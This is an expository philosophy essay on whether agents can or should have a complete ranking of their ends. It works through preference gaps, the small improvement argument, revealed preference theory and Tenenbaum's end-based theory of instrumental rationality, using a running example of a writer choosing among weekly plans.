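# Whether agents can or should rank all their ends, and what follows for utility-function models of agency

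## Ends, rankings and utility functions

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and wants. The standard model gives the agent a single ordering of everything it might choose, from worst to best, and represents that ordering with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred options. Economists apply the model to consumers and firms, and computer scientists build it into machines that plan and act. Philosophers have long argued over its assumption that the agent can compare any two options. People usually want several things that compete for their time and money, and it isn't obvious that anyone has a ranking that settles every such conflict, or would be better off with one.

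### What an agent might rank

Suppose Ana wants to finish a book, care for her father and keep fit. She is choosing between three plans for her week, which leave different amounts of time for each of these ends.

| | Writing | Caring for her father | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 20 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan Y | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| Plan Z | 5 | 8 | 6 |

If she cared only about the book, she would rank the plans X, Y, Z. If she cared only about her father, she would rank them Y, Z, X, and if she cared only about her fitness, Z, X, Y. Each plan comes first once and last once, so no plan is best for everything she wants.

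The book, her father's care and her fitness are Ana's ends. An end is something an agent pursues, either for its own sake or for a further end. (Philosophers sometimes use the word for an action and sometimes for a state of affairs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), but the difference matters little in Ana's case.) She can rank her ends, for instance by holding that her father's care matters more than her fitness. The plans are her options, and an option typically serves several ends, some well and some badly. Each of the three orders above is an end-relative ranking, which sorts the options by how well they achieve one end.

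An agent's ends don't by themselves determine an overall ranking of the options. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum illustrates this with his own life in *Rational Powers in Action II*. He wants to do his job and to read novels, but these ends don't determine whether a life with 3,182 novels and a barely adequate career is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly more done at work. They don't even determine how much novel-reading would be acceptable. Ana's wish to care for her father is indeterminate in the same way, since it doesn't specify how many hours are enough.

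Ana also doesn't know whether 20 hours a week will be enough to finish the book, or whether her father will stay well enough to need only three. In choosing plan X, she is choosing what Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a prospect, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes, where a final outcome describes everything the agent cares about. An agent who has ranked all the final outcomes still has to rank the prospects.

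### Preference, indifference and gaps

The usual starting point is a single relation. Write A ≽ B for "the agent finds A at least as preferable as B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds the other notions out of it. The agent strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent when both hold. Two axioms then turn the relation into an ordering:

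- **Completeness:** for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- **Transitivity:** for any options A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

An agent's preferences can be complete without being transitive. Suppose Ana compares plans two at a time and prefers whichever does better on more of her ends. X beats Y on the book and on fitness. Y beats Z on the book and on her father's care. Z beats X on her father's care and on fitness. She has a preference between every pair, but her preferences form a cycle, so she can't rank the plans from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives an example with the same pattern, a choice between three boxes of Christmas ornaments in which a different coloured ball decides each comparison.

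If completeness fails, there is some pair of options, A and B, for which neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. The agent prefers neither option and isn't indifferent between them. The agent then has a preference gap, and the two options are incommensurable. In Gustafsson's example, a person cannot compare having an apple with having an orange because they are so different.

Some apparent gaps in an agent's preferences arise only because the options are incompletely described. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer", but he would have one if he knew whether it was seven in the morning or a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. So the axioms of utility theory apply to options whose descriptions include everything that matters to the agent.

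Whether an agent's preferences can have gaps also depends on what a preference is. Revealed preference theory, a tradition in economics, defines preference by choice, so whatever you take when you could have had something else is what you (weakly) prefer. That makes gaps impossible, because a person always does something, even if it is refusing to choose. Hausman rejects this definition, using the example of Romeo, who takes poison when he could have eloped with Juliet. Romeo does this because he believes Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to eloping. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so we can't infer preferences from choices alone. Most philosophers therefore treat a preference as a comparative judgement that helps to explain a choice, which makes completeness a substantial assumption. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory suggests that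 an agent might reasonably be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

### From an ordering to numbers

An agent's preferences can be turned into a utility function if they are complete and transitive. Hausman pictures the agent writing the options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. Every option has a place on the page because the preferences are complete, and only one place because they are transitive. Numbering the lines from the bottom up then gives a utility function. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, for example, Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3.

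The numbers can also come from counting. Give each destination the number of destinations, itself included, that the traveller finds it at least as good as. Cardiff gets 3, Bangkok 2 and Amsterdam 1. Transitivity makes the count reliable: if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, it is also at least as good as anything Bangkok is at least as good as, so its count can't be lower. If the traveller strictly prefers Cardiff, its count is higher, because Cardiff counts itself and Bangkok doesn't count Cardiff. For a finite set of options the connection is exact in both directions: a utility function exists if, and only if, the preferences are complete and transitive. (With a continuum of options the two axioms aren't enough. Somebody who ranks cars by fuel efficiency, and looks at acceleration only to break ties, has a complete and transitive ordering that no utility function can represent.)

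The numbers 3, 2 and 1 are only ordinal. They show which option the traveller ranks higher but not by how much, so 100, 2 and −7 would do just as well. Cardiff has more utility because she ranks it higher, so utility is not something she pursues or her reason for choosing Cardiff.

Averaging ordinal numbers therefore gives meaningless results. Suppose one gamble offers equal chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers equal chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble seems better. But relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order and changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now seems better.

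To rank gambles, the numbers have to measure distances between outcomes, and the standard method derives those distances from preferences over gambles. The traveller is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at 3/4, the lottery's expected utility. This is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability, (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1). If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must be at 4, again three quarters of the way up. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but the relative distances between outcomes are not.

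John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when this works. Preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive, and must meet two further axioms. Under continuity, if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is as good as B. Under independence, mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) supplies machine-checked proofs, and the mathematics is not disputed, but the axioms are. Completeness is also more demanding here because it covers every lottery as well as every outcome, so Ana would need a view on how a 37% chance of one possible year compares with a 52% chance of another.

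### The small improvement argument

It is hard to show that anyone has preference gaps rather than a lot of ties, because the two look much alike from the outside. Gustafsson points out that if one replaced all of an orthodox agent's indifference with gaps, the new agent would be equivalent for practical purposes. He proposes that a gap, unlike a tie, can survive a small change to one of the options, such as an added penny.

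Ana has thought about plans X and Y for some time and prefers neither. Now add one hour of writing to X and leave the rest alone. Call the result X+, with 21 hours for the book, 3 for her father and 4 for exercise. Naturally she prefers X+ to X. But when she sets X+ beside Y, she is as stuck as before. The reasoning then goes:

1. Ana doesn't prefer X to Y, and doesn't prefer Y to X.
2. She prefers X+ to X.
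3. She doesn't prefer X+ to Y.
4. If she were indifferent between X and Y, then by transitivity she would prefer X+ to Y, because X+ is better than something she likes exactly as much as Y.
5. So she isn't indifferent between X and Y, and the pair is a preference gap.

No utility function can represent an agent who has no preference between X and Y, and who prefers X+ to X but not to Y. If the function gives X and Y different numbers, it implies a preference between them that she doesn't have. If it gives them the same number and gives X+ a higher number than X, it implies that she prefers X+ to Y, which she doesn't.

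The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces this idea, the small improvement argument, to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and a version Duncan Luce published in 1958. In the best-known example, which Joseph Raz gave in 1986, a person is choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career would still not be better for them than the musical one.

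The argument depends on transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) identify the exact part it needs: an agent who prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C must prefer A to C. They also show that the argument can work with a small worsening. If X is cut to 19 hours of writing and Ana still doesn't prefer Y, a mirror-image condition again rules out indifference between X and Y.

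But as Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, a defender of completeness can use the same judgements to reject transitivity instead. If Ana's preferences are complete and she prefers neither X nor Y to the other, she must be indifferent between them. Since she prefers X+ to X, transitivity would then require her to prefer X+ to Y. She doesn't, so her preferences aren't transitive. Her three judgements are inconsistent with completeness and transitivity together, but they don't determine which axiom to give up. Raleigh is right about the logic, so the argument against completeness needs an independent reason to keep transitivity.

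There are some reasons on each side. Indifference does sometimes fail to be transitive. Line up a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, and a drinker may be indifferent between every pair of neighbours while clearly preferring the first cup to the last. That case depends on differences too small to taste, though, and Ana has no trouble telling X+ from X. In favour of transitivity, John Broome argues that preferences express judgements about what is better, and that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic. It's a good argument if preferences are judgements of that kind. However, other philosophers have argued that the logic of comparative words delivers completeness too, in which case the appeal to language doesn't favour one axiom over the other. The safe conclusion is conditional: if Ana's preferences are transitive and she has reported them correctly,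 she has a gap. (She may instead have a ranking that she can't make out, or it may be vague which plan she prefers.)

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, treats incommensurability as a relation between options that depends on the agent's preferences, so the difference between writing and caring for a parent doesn't by itself explain Ana's trouble. Apples and oranges differ in kind for everybody, yet one shopper may be exactly indifferent between a bag of three apples and four oranges and a bag of one apple and seven oranges, while another has a gap between the same two bags. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, uses the word for values that share no unit of measurement, but holds that the lack of a common unit doesn't always prevent comparison. Ana might have no exchange rate between pages written and afternoons with her father and still be sure that Y is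 better than a plan with 11 hours of writing and none for him.

### Can she, and should she?

Whether agents can have a complete ranking is a separate question from whether they should. Nobody has a list of all possible options in their head, but completeness may not require one. Gustafsson compares preferences to a pocket calculator, which stores no table of sums but uses a small procedure to produce any sum on demand. If a preference is a disposition to rank two options when one compares them, a limited mind could in principle have complete preferences. But Ana's procedure might not return an answer for X and Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences distinguishes gaps in a ranking that an agent can close in exactly one way, perhaps by thinking harder or finding out more, from gaps she could close in several ways and gaps she cannot close at all. Unless Ana's gap can be closed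 in exactly one way, it makes no sense to say that she had a ranking all along and hadn't yet found it.

The other question is whether agents should have a complete ranking. Gustafsson holds that rationality requires it. Hausman thinks it isn't irrational to be unable to rank some alternatives, but he adds that people who can't compare their options can't choose between them on the basis of reasons. Many gaps in a ranking are harmless, since someone who knows which of five things she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Ana's gap matters because she has to act on Monday and X and Y are both still candidates.

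Whether agents can rank all their ends is a separate question from whether they should. Ana could make up a complete ranking by awarding two points for each hour with her father and one for each hour of anything else, which would give Y 35 points, X 30 and Z 27. This would show that she can have a complete ranking, but not that she would be wise to live by it.

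## The case for a complete ranking

Some philosophers and economists argue that an agent needs a complete ranking of her ends because otherwise she has no rational way to settle conflicts between them. Others defend the ranking as only a summary of the choices she makes, so she never has to consult it or even know that she has it.

### One standard for conflicting ends

John Stuart Mill set out the argument from conflict in *A System of Logic* (1843). If there were several ultimate principles of conduct, the same action might be right by one and wrong by another, and people would need "some more general principle, as umpire between them". That principle would then be the ultimate one, so Mill concluded that there can be only one. He expected it to govern choices between ends in prudence and policy as well as in morality. He added that people who did without a universal standard still relied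 on an order of priority, since they supposed that we know by an inborn moral sense what our principles are and which of them should give way.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick challenged people who value truth, beauty and freedom for their own sakes, as well as happiness, to say how they decide between these ends. They have to choose whether to pursue truth rather than beauty, and how far to pursue either when they foresee that somebody will suffer for it, so they need a principle that compares these ends with one another and with happiness. They could avoid the comparison with happiness only by holding that happiness is worth nothing, which Sidgwick thought paradoxical. He could neither find nor construct a systematic answer, except to measure every end by the happiness it produces, and this finally led him to utilitarianism.

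Even if every conflict needs something to settle it, Mill hasn't shown that the same thing must settle them all. Ana might settle clashes between the book and exercise by asking which she would regret neglecting, and clashes between the book and her father by asking what she has promised him. Mill could reply that separate tests may produce another cycle, putting the book above exercise, exercise above her father's care, and her father's care above the book. To avoid cycles, her verdicts must form an ordering, but they can do that without a common standard. The reply also doesn't show that she must reach a verdict in every case. Even a common standard such as happiness would leave some conflicts unsettled if some pleasures couldn't be compared with others.

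Richardson (1994), in *Is commensurability a prerequisite of rational choice?*, adapts an example from Kant in which you are listening to an enlightening philosophy lecture and have to leave if you want to join your family for dinner. Many philosophers and non-philosophers assume that you can't decide rationally without a way to measure one option against the other. Richardson calls the underlying thesis strong commensurability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as the claim that one common value always yields a true ranking of the two options. Richardson agrees that we have good reason to bring our concerns into some kind of system, because we want to avoid conflicts, but he denies that the system needs a single measure.

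Someone who sides with Mill can still argue, more narrowly, that you can't explain why you chose dinner *instead of* the lecture unless you have compared them, even if you can say why each is worthwhile. Whether this matters depends on what rational choice requires. In *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, Tenenbaum (2024) describes as appealing the view that a person may choose any option that isn't worse than another. If that view is right, you can choose dinner rationally without having any reason to think it better.

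### Scarce means and ranked ends

Economists came to the ranking by thinking about scarcity. Lionel Robbins (1932) defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means that have alternative uses, and he began with an isolated man who divides his day between work and leisure. In the first edition of his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, three conditions force the man to choose: he wants both income and leisure, he doesn't have enough of either, and he can spend his time on either. In the revised edition, Robbins added that the man's wants must differ in importance. Someone with two equally important ends and enough means for only one would be like the ass in the fable, paralysed between two equally attractive bundles of hay. Robbins explained in a footnote that he had first left this condition out as an unnecessary refinement, but that the "hierarchy of ends"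 was too important in the theory of value to leave unstated.

The fable is weak support for the hierarchy. A hungry person between two equally good meals picks one and eats it, so a choice between equally important ends is arbitrary but still possible. A hierarchy of ends also wouldn't be enough for the man to plan his day. He wants some income and some leisure, so he has to compare a ninth hour of work with another hour of rest, and he can't settle that comparison just by judging that income matters more than leisure.

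Robbins's account of rationality also requires less than a complete ranking. He thought economics couldn't establish which ends people should prefer, only how much of one end they must give up for another. A rational choice, for him, was one made with "complete awareness of the alternatives rejected". Ana knows that plan X gives her ten more hours of writing and three more of exercise than plan Y, but nine fewer with her father. She can therefore meet Robbins's standard even though she has no preference between the plans.

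In *Epistemological Problems of Economics*, Ludwig von Mises held that the concept of action implies a scale of value and importance, so anyone who acts has such a scale. But this claim needs an argument that no one can act without ranking their ends, and Ana's case is a reason to doubt that this is true.

### Consistent rates of exchange

A more exact argument starts from waste. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) describes an experiment in which people read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the choice. Yudkowsky points out that hospital equipment also saves lives, so Robert is weighing the boy's life against the lives of other patients.

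Suppose Robert funds one programme that saves a life for every $100,000 and another that saves a life for every $1,000,000. If the cheaper programme can use extra money equally well, moving $1,000,000 to it from the expensive one saves ten lives and loses one, a net gain of nine. In any list of programmes, if Robert has funded something that costs more per life than something he turned down, he can save more lives by moving the money in the same way. Once he has made every such improvement, nothing he funds costs more per life than anything he rejects, so he behaves as if he had put a consistent price on a life.

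Robert needn't have any price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, with no programmes in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. He may think it wrong to put a price on life, and may just keep rearranging his budget until he can't see how to save anyone else. Yudkowsky notes that the single price holds only when the programmes are small enough relative to his budget. With $100 million to spend, Robert has to turn down a $200 million programme however many lives it would save.

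So far Robert has one end, saving as many lives as possible, and money is only a means to it. The argument therefore shows how to pursue one end efficiently, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't yet apply to Ana's choice between her father and her book.

Yudkowsky extends the argument by dropping the assumption that Robert counts every life equally. Suppose Robert gives up the chance to save eight old people in order to save two children. Elsewhere in the hospital, he twice gives up the chance to save one child in order to save two old people. He has saved the same number of children as he would have without these trades, but four fewer old people. Those four die because he treated a child's life as worth four old people's lives in one place and two in another. Yudkowsky works through a similar case with apples and oranges. This version assumes only that Robert would rather save more people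 in each group, other things being equal, and doesn't depend on how much a child's life is worth.

This does apply to Ana. Recall plan X+, which is plan X with an extra hour of writing. Suppose that in one week she has to choose between X and Y, and in the next week between X+ and Y. She has no preference in either case, so she might take X and then Y. Compare that with taking Y and then X+:

| Total hours over two weeks | Writing | Caring for her father | Exercise |
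|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Y, then X+ | 31 | 15 | 5 |

If it doesn't matter which week the hours fall in, she has lost an hour of writing for nothing. An agent with a complete and transitive ranking wouldn't do this. If she found X at least as good as Y, she would prefer X+ to Y and choose X+ in the second week.

That is a strong argument for making choices that fit together, but a weaker one for having a ranking. Ana could take X and then X+, or Y both times, or Y and then X+, and none of these wastes anything. Avoiding waste doesn't tell her which to choose. Having taken X in the first week, she can remember that and take X+ in the second, without ever having preferred X to Y. (Defenders of completeness use money pumps, series of trades that leave an agent worse off by her own lights, to argue that she can't always protect herself so easily.)

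A complete ranking also doesn't require fixed rates of exchange. Suppose Ana has a free day and can spend ten hours writing, ten hours with her father, or four hours on each because she has to travel between them. She picks the balanced day. No fixed rate makes that the best choice. If an hour with her father counts as *r* hours of writing, the balanced day scores 4 + 4*r*. It matches the day of writing only if *r* is at least 1.5, and it matches the day with her father only if *r* is at most two thirds. Yet no other option gives her as much of both, and she may have a complete ranking with the balanced day at the top. A fixed rate becomes compelling only when she can combine her options. If she had many free days, she could alternate between writing and seeing her father, and average five hours of each per day instead of four.

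### One ranking for a whole life

The argument from waste applies to whichever choices we consider together, so one might ask why we should stop at two weeks. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim sets out the case for not stopping, though he rejects it. Suppose Steve prefers seafood to steak when he compares holidays but not when he compares lunches. His preferences are coherent within each decision but not across the two, and it seems that they should be, because both decisions are part of a larger one about how to live. If Steve had a coherent ranking of possible lives, he could use it to settle every smaller question. This is probably the most ambitious form of the claim that rationality requires a complete ranking.

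Kim objects that nobody can rank every outcome. Any outcome might turn up in some decision, and a lottery might even offer you a donkey wearing a blue hat. To be ready for every decision, you would have to compare outcomes described in enough detail to settle every question you could ask about your life, and no human being can grasp such a description. Kim compares this to ranking dog alarms, which are too high-pitched for people to hear, by how startling they sound. It would be silly to insist that your ranking be transitive, because you can't rank the sounds at all. If "ought" implies "can", people aren't required to have a coherent ranking of everything.

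Gustafsson's pocket calculator analogy offers a partial answer, since an agent might have a procedure for comparing options without storing the results. But a calculator needs the numbers before it can add them, and Kim argues that we can't take in the options. A defender might make the weaker claim that we should be as coherent as we can manage. That is reasonable advice, but someone can follow it and still have many gaps in their ranking.

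### A ranking that nobody consults

A more radical reply to Kim is that the agent never needs to rank anything in thought. Revealed preference theory allows this reply because it treats a utility function as a summary of what someone chooses. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson, who set out in 1938 to eliminate "the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics. Economists had come to doubt that anyone could measure utility, so Samuelson looked for conditions that applied to choices alone.

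A shopper has $7, and apples and oranges cost $1 each. She buys three apples and four oranges. She could have bought five apples and two oranges for the same money, so by Samuelson's definition she has revealed a preference for the bundle she chose. Later the price of apples rises to $2 and she has $12. If she now spends it on five apples and two oranges, she contradicts her earlier choice, because her original bundle would have cost only $10. Samuelson's condition rules out such reversals. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened it to rule out longer cycles, and showed that choices which meet the stronger condition match those of someone maximising a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases.

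Camerer et al. (2004), in *How can neuroscience inform economics*, explain that the consistency condition keeps the theory from being circular, even though it says that people choose what they prefer and that what they prefer is what they choose. If someone reveals a preference for A over B and later chooses B over A, the theory is false of her.

Leonard Savage gave uncertain prospects a similar treatment in 1954. He understood preferences as dispositions to choose. Anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, which include completeness, behaves as if she gave each event a probability and maximised expected utility, even if she does no calculations.

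The "as if" reading, on which the theory is only about what people choose, is the main reply to the charge that nobody has a complete ranking in mind. Its defenders can agree with critics that people don't consult a list when they choose, and have never thought about most of the things they might choose between. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer give an example, which Econlib (2006) quotes. If drug addicts' purchases turned out to satisfy Houthakker's condition, it would be absurd to conclude that addicts just maximise a utility function and therefore have no limbic system (a part of the brain involved in emotion). The theory is neutral about how the brain produces the choices. Psychological evidence can still challenge it because, as Econlib points out, economists also make assumptions about the probabilities people assign to events, and psychologists can test those.

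In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma argues that the preferences in these models don't seem to be mental states. In one of her examples, a woman drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To represent her as consistent, we have to say that she prefers coffee on days without an important meeting and tea on days with one. But on Monday she thought only about the taste of coffee and not about meetings, although she would have acted differently if she'd had an important one that day. So the detailed preference accurately describes her choices, but not what she was thinking.

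Beck replies that a preference could still be a mental state if we identify mental states by what they do. On this approach, called functionalism, whatever inside a person makes her choose coffee or tea in the right circumstances counts as her preference. Economists could still ignore the details of psychology, because they wouldn't need to know how that state works. If Beck is right, we can use the "as if" method without believing that preferences are only patterns of choice.

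### What choices leave open

An economist who constructs a utility function assumes, rather than discovers, that a person's preferences are complete. Nobody can observe every choice a person might make, so economists start with a family of utility functions, use observed choices to estimate which function fits best, and infer what the person would choose in other cases. Every function in the family ranks every option, so the estimate will rank any two options whether or not the person does. Wang says that Samuelson's approach has no room for incommensurable options because it assumes completeness from the start.

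A defender could drop that assumption and look for gaps in the record of choices. Suppose that over many weeks Ana sometimes takes X and sometimes Y when those are her options. She also sometimes takes X+ and sometimes Y, but she always takes X+ over X. This is the pattern in the small improvement argument, and a gap would explain it. But so would Raleigh's alternative, complete preferences that aren't transitive. Her choices are the same either way, so we would need other evidence, such as what she says about them. (*How mindless is standard economics really?* argues more generally that standard economics has content that no general procedure based on choices can reveal.)

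A further problem arises if Ana chooses between X and Y only once. She has to do something on Monday, and if she takes X, an observer will record a preference for X, though she might tell him that she could just as well have tossed a coin. The usual answer is that economists use "preference" in a technical sense. In Beck's example, an economist who tells a waiter that she prefers red wine to white can be reporting her state of mind, although at work she uses the same word for a pattern in people's choices. That usage is coherent, but it doesn't answer critics of completeness. They accept that Ana will take one plan or the other, but deny that she has compared the plans and found one better or both equally good. The technical sense also makes it odd to say that she *ought* to have complete preferences, since she couldn't fail to have them.

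Preferences in the technical sense also seem unable to explain anything. If preferring the vegetarian dish just is choosing it, you can't explain why someone chose it by saying that she preferred it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an economist can explain choices without giving a cause, by unifying them, which means showing that many different choices fit one pattern. This is a good defence when there is a pattern to find, but it doesn't help with Ana's choice on Monday, because a single choice between two plans gives the economist nothing to unify.

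### When any behaviour fits

The technical sense of preference leads to another difficulty. Suppose Ana chooses plan X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. No ranking of the three plans fits these choices. But an observer could describe what she chose in more detail, as "X when the alternative was Y" and so on. There are now six options instead of three, and each appears in only one choice. If the three she took have a utility of 1 and the three she turned down have a utility of 0, she has maximised utility every time.

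We can do the same for anyone by including the exact time and place in the description of each option, then giving 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The resulting function fits someone who decides everything by rolling dice as well as it fits someone who plans every hour of the day. Everyone maximises a utility function in this sense, so we learn nothing about a person from knowing that they do, and we can't use it to predict what they will do next (the triviality objection).

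One answer is to fix the descriptions before looking at the choices. Samuelson's shopper chooses between quantities of apples and oranges, and if the theory allows no other differences between her options, her purchases can refute it. But fixed descriptions can be too coarse. If the only options are "coffee" and "tea", the woman with the meeting seems to change her mind for no reason.

A better answer is to count only the differences that matter to the agent. The meeting matters to the coffee drinker, so her choices are consistent. It probably doesn't matter to Ana that Y was the alternative when she took X, so her cycle is a real inconsistency. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts what she calls a limited mentalism. On this view, we need to know something about an agent's mind to say what her options are, but her preferences among those options can still be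 facts about behaviour. The same approach works for people with false beliefs. When Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado, the option she has chosen is to eat what she takes to be avocado.

Thoma's answer seems right, but it weakens the reply to the critics. If an observer has to know what matters to Ana before he can construct her utility function, he can't also say that what goes on in her mind is irrelevant, and he might find there that she is undecided between X and Y.

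### Evaluating and guiding

Suppose Ana asks a defender of the "as if" reading which plan she should choose. He can't look up the answer in her utility function, because he constructs the function from her choices and she hasn't made this one yet. He may be able to predict her choice from her past ones. But she asked for advice, and she may be wondering whether to go on living as she has.

A theory of rationality might evaluate agents or guide them. A theory that evaluates agents tests their choices, regardless of how they arrived at them. Tenenbaum says that the principles of a guiding theory must also explain what a person does when she acts rationally. If decision theory were a guiding theory, Ana would act on her preferences, and they would roughly fit the axioms because she had some implicit grasp that the axioms were sound. He notes that decision theorists don't usually claim this,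 and that some, such as James Joyce, explicitly reject it. Kim draws a related distinction between two readings of the utility function. It may measure how strongly an agent desires things, or it may only restate her preferences in numbers, in which case she can't use it to work out what to prefer.

An evaluating theory can still help someone who is deliberating. If Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, he can compare the cost per life across his list and move the money accordingly, so he can also use the test of his budget to improve it. The test is less helpful when there are several ends. Ana has four possible sequences of choices over her two weeks, and the test rules out only one, taking X and then Y. If she has already made that mistake, she can't use the test to work out which of the two choices she should regret.

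Some defenders of a common standard wanted it mainly for evaluation as well. Sidgwick thought people are usually happier when they don't aim at happiness all the time, so they do well to pursue truth or beauty for its own sake. For him, happiness was the final test of how far they should go. But he thought someone could apply the test in a "cool hour" and change course.

Mill defends the complete ranking by arguing that people need something to decide between their ends. Another defence is that everyone's behaviour can be described by such a ranking. The two defences don't support each other, because a ranking constructed from choices doesn't settle a conflict until the agent has settled it herself. So the second defence wouldn't answer critics who say that nobody has a ranking that can decide between their ends. Tenenbaum wants a theory that guides people, and he builds it from their ends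 instead of their preferences.

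## The view that ends come first and rankings are local

Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) sets out an alternative to decision theory that he calls the Extended Theory of Rationality, where "extended" refers to time. Ana, for example, can't write her book just by choosing to. She has to work on it for months, stopping to eat, sleep and visit her father, and when she begins she hasn't settled how long it will be or how good it has to be. Tenenbaum thinks almost everything people do is like this, even baking a cake, so he starts from the pursuit of ends over time instead of from what an agent prefers at a moment.

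The theory covers only instrumental rationality, which means pursuing your ends well, whatever they are. If Tenenbaum wanted to put up a monument to the philosopher Jakob Fries in his back garden, he could use the theory to criticise himself for never buying any stone, but not for wanting the monument.

### Taking the means to an end

Tenenbaum (2023) explains in *Precis of rational powers in action* that a theory of instrumental rationality takes some attitude as given and derives something from it. In decision theory, the agent moves from preferences to a choice, while in Tenenbaum's theory she moves from one action to another. For example, she is making a cake, so she makes the batter.

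The rule that connects the two actions is the principle of derivation, which Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, quotes from the book. In outline:

1. You are pursuing A.
2. Pursuing B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ together is a sufficient means to pursuing A.
3. So you pursue each of them, while also pursuing the rest.

Ana's book needs research, drafting and revision, and any one of these would be pointless without the others, which is why the conclusion covers the whole set. She is irrational if she is writing the book and knowingly takes no set of means that would be enough to finish it. (Tenenbaum has a parallel rule for means that only contribute to an end.)

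A ban on incompatible ends follows from this principle. If Ana has two ends and can't achieve both, she can't take sufficient means to each, so she has to give up or change at least one. Sometimes a conflict involves more than two ends. Twenty hours of writing and twelve with her father might fit into her week until she adds six hours of exercise. Tenenbaum holds that instrumental rationality has no other basic principles.

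Ordinary behaviour is far more rational on this view than on decision theory. Tenenbaum describes spacing out on the subway on his way to work. At any moment he could have graded a paper, read a book, played a game on his phone or moved to a slightly better seat. If any of these had more utility than sitting there, he fell short of decision theory's ideal by not considering it. A decision theorist will say that nobody can weigh up everything, so people do well to use rules of thumb. But Tenenbaum thinks he has nothing to excuse, because he was riding the subway to get to work and he got there.

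Brunero objects that people can be irrational before they have started to act. Suppose you intend to swim in a race tomorrow and know that you have to register online, but the deadline is about to pass and you haven't registered. That seems irrational, although you haven't yet done anything towards swimming. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, replies that if you turned down a party because of the race, you were already pursuing it. If you really have done nothing, he suggests that the fault may lie in your beliefs rather than your practical reasoning. The gap in the view looks small, and Brunero himself considers closing it by counting intentions as starting points too.

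### The singer who takes up running

Tenenbaum's main example of a conflict is a person whose only end in life is singing, until she discovers marathon running. On her first training run she gets out of breath and her singing suffers, and when she stops to hit a note properly she is no longer training. She can't sing as much as possible and also be as good a runner as possible, so she has to change at least one of these ends. She could give up singing, give up running, sing a lot and be a decent runner, or run seriously and sing from time to time. On Tenenbaum's theory, she must revise her ends, but any of these revisions would be rational.

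In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum doesn't see why she should follow the stronger desire, unless "stronger" just means that she has more reason to act on it. A rule to follow the strongest desire would be a claim about what is worth pursuing, and so would go beyond instrumental rationality. He is also unimpressed by a procedure from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, in which someone asks her to choose between many hypothetical lotteries over singing and running until they can construct a full ranking from her answers. She could answer all the questions, but her answers wouldn't necessarily reflect anything she was already disposed to do.

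A more interesting argument is that her revision, unlike a peace treaty, can end the conflict without fixing a border. Settling which hours belong to singing and which to running would amount to a preference ordering, but she doesn't have to do that. She can aim to sing enough for someone who is also training, and to train enough for someone who also sings. She can achieve both of these ends, so they don't conflict, and neither specifies exactly how to divide her hours.

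### The Toleration Constraint

Tenenbaum defends this permissiveness with what he calls the Toleration Constraint, which holds that a theory of instrumental rationality shouldn't prescribe what people pursue or care about, only that they pursue it efficiently and coherently. Decision theorists similarly don't think it is irrational in itself to prefer the destruction of a university to scratching your finger. Tenenbaum argues that if they tolerate that, they should also tolerate his having no view on how many novels are worth a slightly worse career. Completeness rules this out, so Tenenbaum thinks decision theory restricts what people can care about, although its defenders present it as neutral.

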